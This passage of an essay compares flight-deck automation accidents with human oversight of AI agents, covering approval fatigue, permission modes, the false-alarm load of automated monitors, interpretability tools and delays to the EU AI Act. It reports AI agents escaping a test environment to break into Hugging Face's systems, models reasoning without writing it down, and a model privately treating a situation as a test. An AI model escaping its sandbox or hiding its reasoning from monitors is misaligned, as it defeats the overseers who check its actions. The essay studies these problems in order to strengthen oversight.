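The Strasbourg crew had 58 seconds, and no pilot can pause an airliner in mid-air to think. Someone overseeing an AI agent can often pause it, read what it has done, ask a colleague and restore a backup. Much of what went wrong in the four accidents would have mattered less if the crews could have paused too.

However, extra time helps only people who have a reason to use it. The Virgin Australia crew had about eight minutes to notice their falling speed, but nothing prompted them to check it.

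A recent AI incident follows the same pattern over a much longer period. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents had left a readable record, but nobody acted on it in time. According to OpenAI's report, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the software that now monitors its agents' written reasoning was not running at the time. OpenAI estimated that this software would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, whereas the Strasbourg crew had about a minute. The estimate may be generous, since OpenAI made it with hindsight about its own monitor.

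One remedy is to require a person's approval for each action, which builds a pause into the work. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 10,000 would cause harm (both figures are illustrative). The overseer then meets a harmful request once in 50 working days:

10,000 / 200 = 50

On 49 days out of 50, the overseer is right to approve every request. Like a pilot whose altitude hold button has always worked, the overseer learns to expect no problems and may stop reading the requests.

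Constant approval also uses up the time the agent was supposed to save, so some AI coding agents let users choose how much to approve. In one setting the agent asks before it changes a file or runs a command, in another it goes ahead without asking, and in a third it only writes a plan. These are modes in the flight-deck sense, because the same instruction has different consequences in each. A user who believes the agent is only planning could ask it to "clean up the old files" and lose them. The aviation research applies almost directly, since the permission rules are usually ordinary fixed software wrapped around the learned model. To measure how often users get the setting wrong, researchers could use the methods Sarter and Woods used on pilots, asking users what the agent will do next and then watching them deal with a realistic task.

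Pausing an agent doesn't undo what it has done, just as disconnecting the autopilots at Nagoya did not move the stabilizer back. A programmer who stops an agent halfway through rewriting a large program has to understand the half-finished work before continuing or reversing it. Dekker and Woods argue that taking over by hand becomes harder, and sometimes impossible, as automation grows more powerful and central to the work. They therefore want people to be able to redirect automation while it is running, not just switch it off.

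### Asking the system what it is doing

Pilots asked each other "what's it doing now?" because they could not ask the autopilot. A language model can answer questions in plain sentences and explain again if the user doesn't follow. The A320 pilot who pushed the altitude knob and got no climb could have asked such an assistant why.

An assistant could look up that answer because the autopilot's rules are written down. A language model has no such rulebook, and its explanation of its own behaviour is another output of the same system. At Amsterdam, the right-hand altimeter could show that the left one was wrong because the two were separate instruments. Asking a model why it did something is more like reading the left altimeter twice. The explanation may be correct, but its fluency is not evidence that it describes what caused the behaviour.

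A model's written reasoning is more useful than an explanation after the fact, because the model produces it while working on the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In AISI's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

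One test measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best among the tested models. The times are estimates of difficulty, and a mathematics test can't show how often models leave out their reasoning in ordinary work. It does show that a short or empty record no longer means the model did little reasoning.

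*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting the reasoning into words. The model's written reasoning may therefore resemble the annunciator on the Virgin Australia flight, which was accurate but left out what the pilots needed to know.

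This has made it more urgent to read the model's internal activity directly. Anthropic researchers described one way to do so in May 2026. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model as a pair. An activation is a list of numbers, *h*, that represents the model's internal state at one point in its computation. The method has three steps:

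1. The first copy, *V*, turns the numbers into a written description: *t* = *V*(*h*).
2. The second copy, *R*, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers: *ĥ* = *R*(*t*).
3. Training adjusts both copies to bring *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*.

A description scores well if *R* can rebuild the numbers from it. The training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true, or even for making sense to a human reader, but they became more informative as training went on in all three Claude models the researchers tried. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases in which the model's internal activity represented the situation as a test although its output didn't mention this. The researchers backed up such findings with independent methods.

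This is probably the best evidence that examining an AI system's internal activity can reveal things that questioning the system does not. But specialists did this work during an audit before release. An ordinary user in the middle of a task still has about as little access to the model's internal activity as a pilot on approach had to the autopilot's specification. Anthropic now uses such tools in the monitors it runs on its models, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The tools are also not yet routine in investigations. Henry searched the reports on the Hugging Face incident by OpenAI and by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and found no mention of interpretability.

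### Software that reads everything

Pilots glance at the annunciator only occasionally, but a program can read every line of an AI agent's record as fast as the agent writes it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that developers typically use one advanced AI system to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. On this view, the research on human vigilance hardly matters, because people no longer do the first check. Aviation has had automated monitors for decades, including stall and ground proximity warnings.

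A monitor does save attention, but someone still has to deal with its alerts. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful, and the monitor catches nine of the ten. The workload depends mostly on how often it flags a harmless action by mistake. If a person needs five minutes to check each alert, the illustrative figures come out like this:

| Harmless actions flagged by mistake | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Checking time a day |
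|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,009 | 1% | 84 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 109 | 8% | 9 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 19 | 47% | 1.6 hours |

A monitor that is right about 99% of harmless actions would produce enough alerts to occupy ten people full time, and 99% of those alerts would be false. Air Inter rejected early ground proximity warnings because of false alarms. The last row of the table looks manageable, but it requires a very accurate monitor, which still misses one harmful action a day.

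A company could let the monitor block actions without human approval. This removes the delay but moves authority from people to the monitor, much as Airbus's fixed limits move it to the flight control computers. Both arrangements depend on the designers' foresight. People would also need to know when the monitor is working and what it doesn't cover, as the San Francisco crew needed to know about their low-speed safeguard. Rayo and colleagues found that automated safeguards can delay the crew's diagnosis by missing a failure, or prompt the wrong response by raising a false alert. Woods concludes that people need new kinds of feedback when they monitor automation that is itself monitoring other automation.

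Machine reading also leaves work for people after an incident. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, spent six days on site at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. At ten minutes each, reading them all would take one person about 217 hours, or 27 working days. Software can do much of this reading, but investigators then have to judge how far to trust its summary.

### No rulebook to check against

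Rushby could say exactly what counted as an error when he searched his model of the altitude capture, and engineers can verify an autopilot against its specification. EASA notes that a learned system's behaviour may be difficult to describe fully through requirements, and that it is inseparable from the data and training that produced it. Regulators therefore have to examine how the developer chose the data and how the system performs across the range of situations it is supposed to handle.

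In one sense a neural network, the kind of program inside a language model, is as readable as an autopilot, because anyone who has all its numbers can run it and see what it produces for a given input. Developers can therefore try a copy on thousands of situations before they rely on it, which pilots could not do. But they have no shorter description that would tell them what happens in the situations they didn't try, whereas a description with three cases was enough for Rushby's repaired altitude capture.

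Researchers disagree about whether shorter descriptions of neural networks exist. In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, that it had shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic. Cammarata is much more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that networks mix unrelated ideas in the same neuron (a small computing unit), and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of adjustable numbers. In the image model he studied most closely, ordinary design improvements made 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. He presents this as a working hypothesis.

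Even if Cammarata is right, the flight-deck record gives a reason for caution. Pilots could usually explain what a single mode did, but they were surprised by how modes, targets and systems affected one another, as at San Francisco. A catalogue of neurons would be a great scientific advance, but it would be like a list of modes. To foresee a model's behaviour, people would also need to understand how the neurons interact.

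A learned system may also change faster than its overseer can learn it. EASA lists model updates among the things AI systems may be sensitive to. An airliner's mode logic stays largely the same for years, yet the A320 pilots Hutchins followed were still revising their ideas about managed modes after 18 months. Someone who supervises an AI agent may get a new model several times in that period. Each one could handle the same instruction slightly differently, and much of what the supervisor learned from the old one may no longer apply.

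### Human oversight as a legal duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, disregard its output and stop it. Requiring both understanding and the ability to override is sensible in light of the flight-deck record.

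These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late, and the law firm Garrigues reports that the change took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline. FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, lists human oversight among the postponed requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), in a version updated in October 2026, gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for uses the Act names as high-risk, such as credit scoring and employment screening, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. By October 2026, only one of the standards for showing compliance had appeared, and it concerned quality management. The rest, including any that would define effective oversight in practice, were still in development.

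In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. They classify AI by level. At level 1 the AI helps a person gather information or decide, and at level 2 it takes some decisions and actions under human oversight. At level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention while it is running. A draft from June 2026 covers level 3 for the first time, including operations in which the human user is somewhere else or not present at all. Safety in those operations would have to depend far more on verification, since nobody would be in a position to notice a surprise and take over.

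For the lower levels, EASA states that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. People also need training, alerts, a workable override and a way to recover. Without these, the overseer named on paper could become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. EASA suggests that regulators ask each applicant, "Is the expected human role realistic in normal and abnormal operations?" Boeing would have had trouble defending its assumptions about how pilots would handle MCAS if asked that question.
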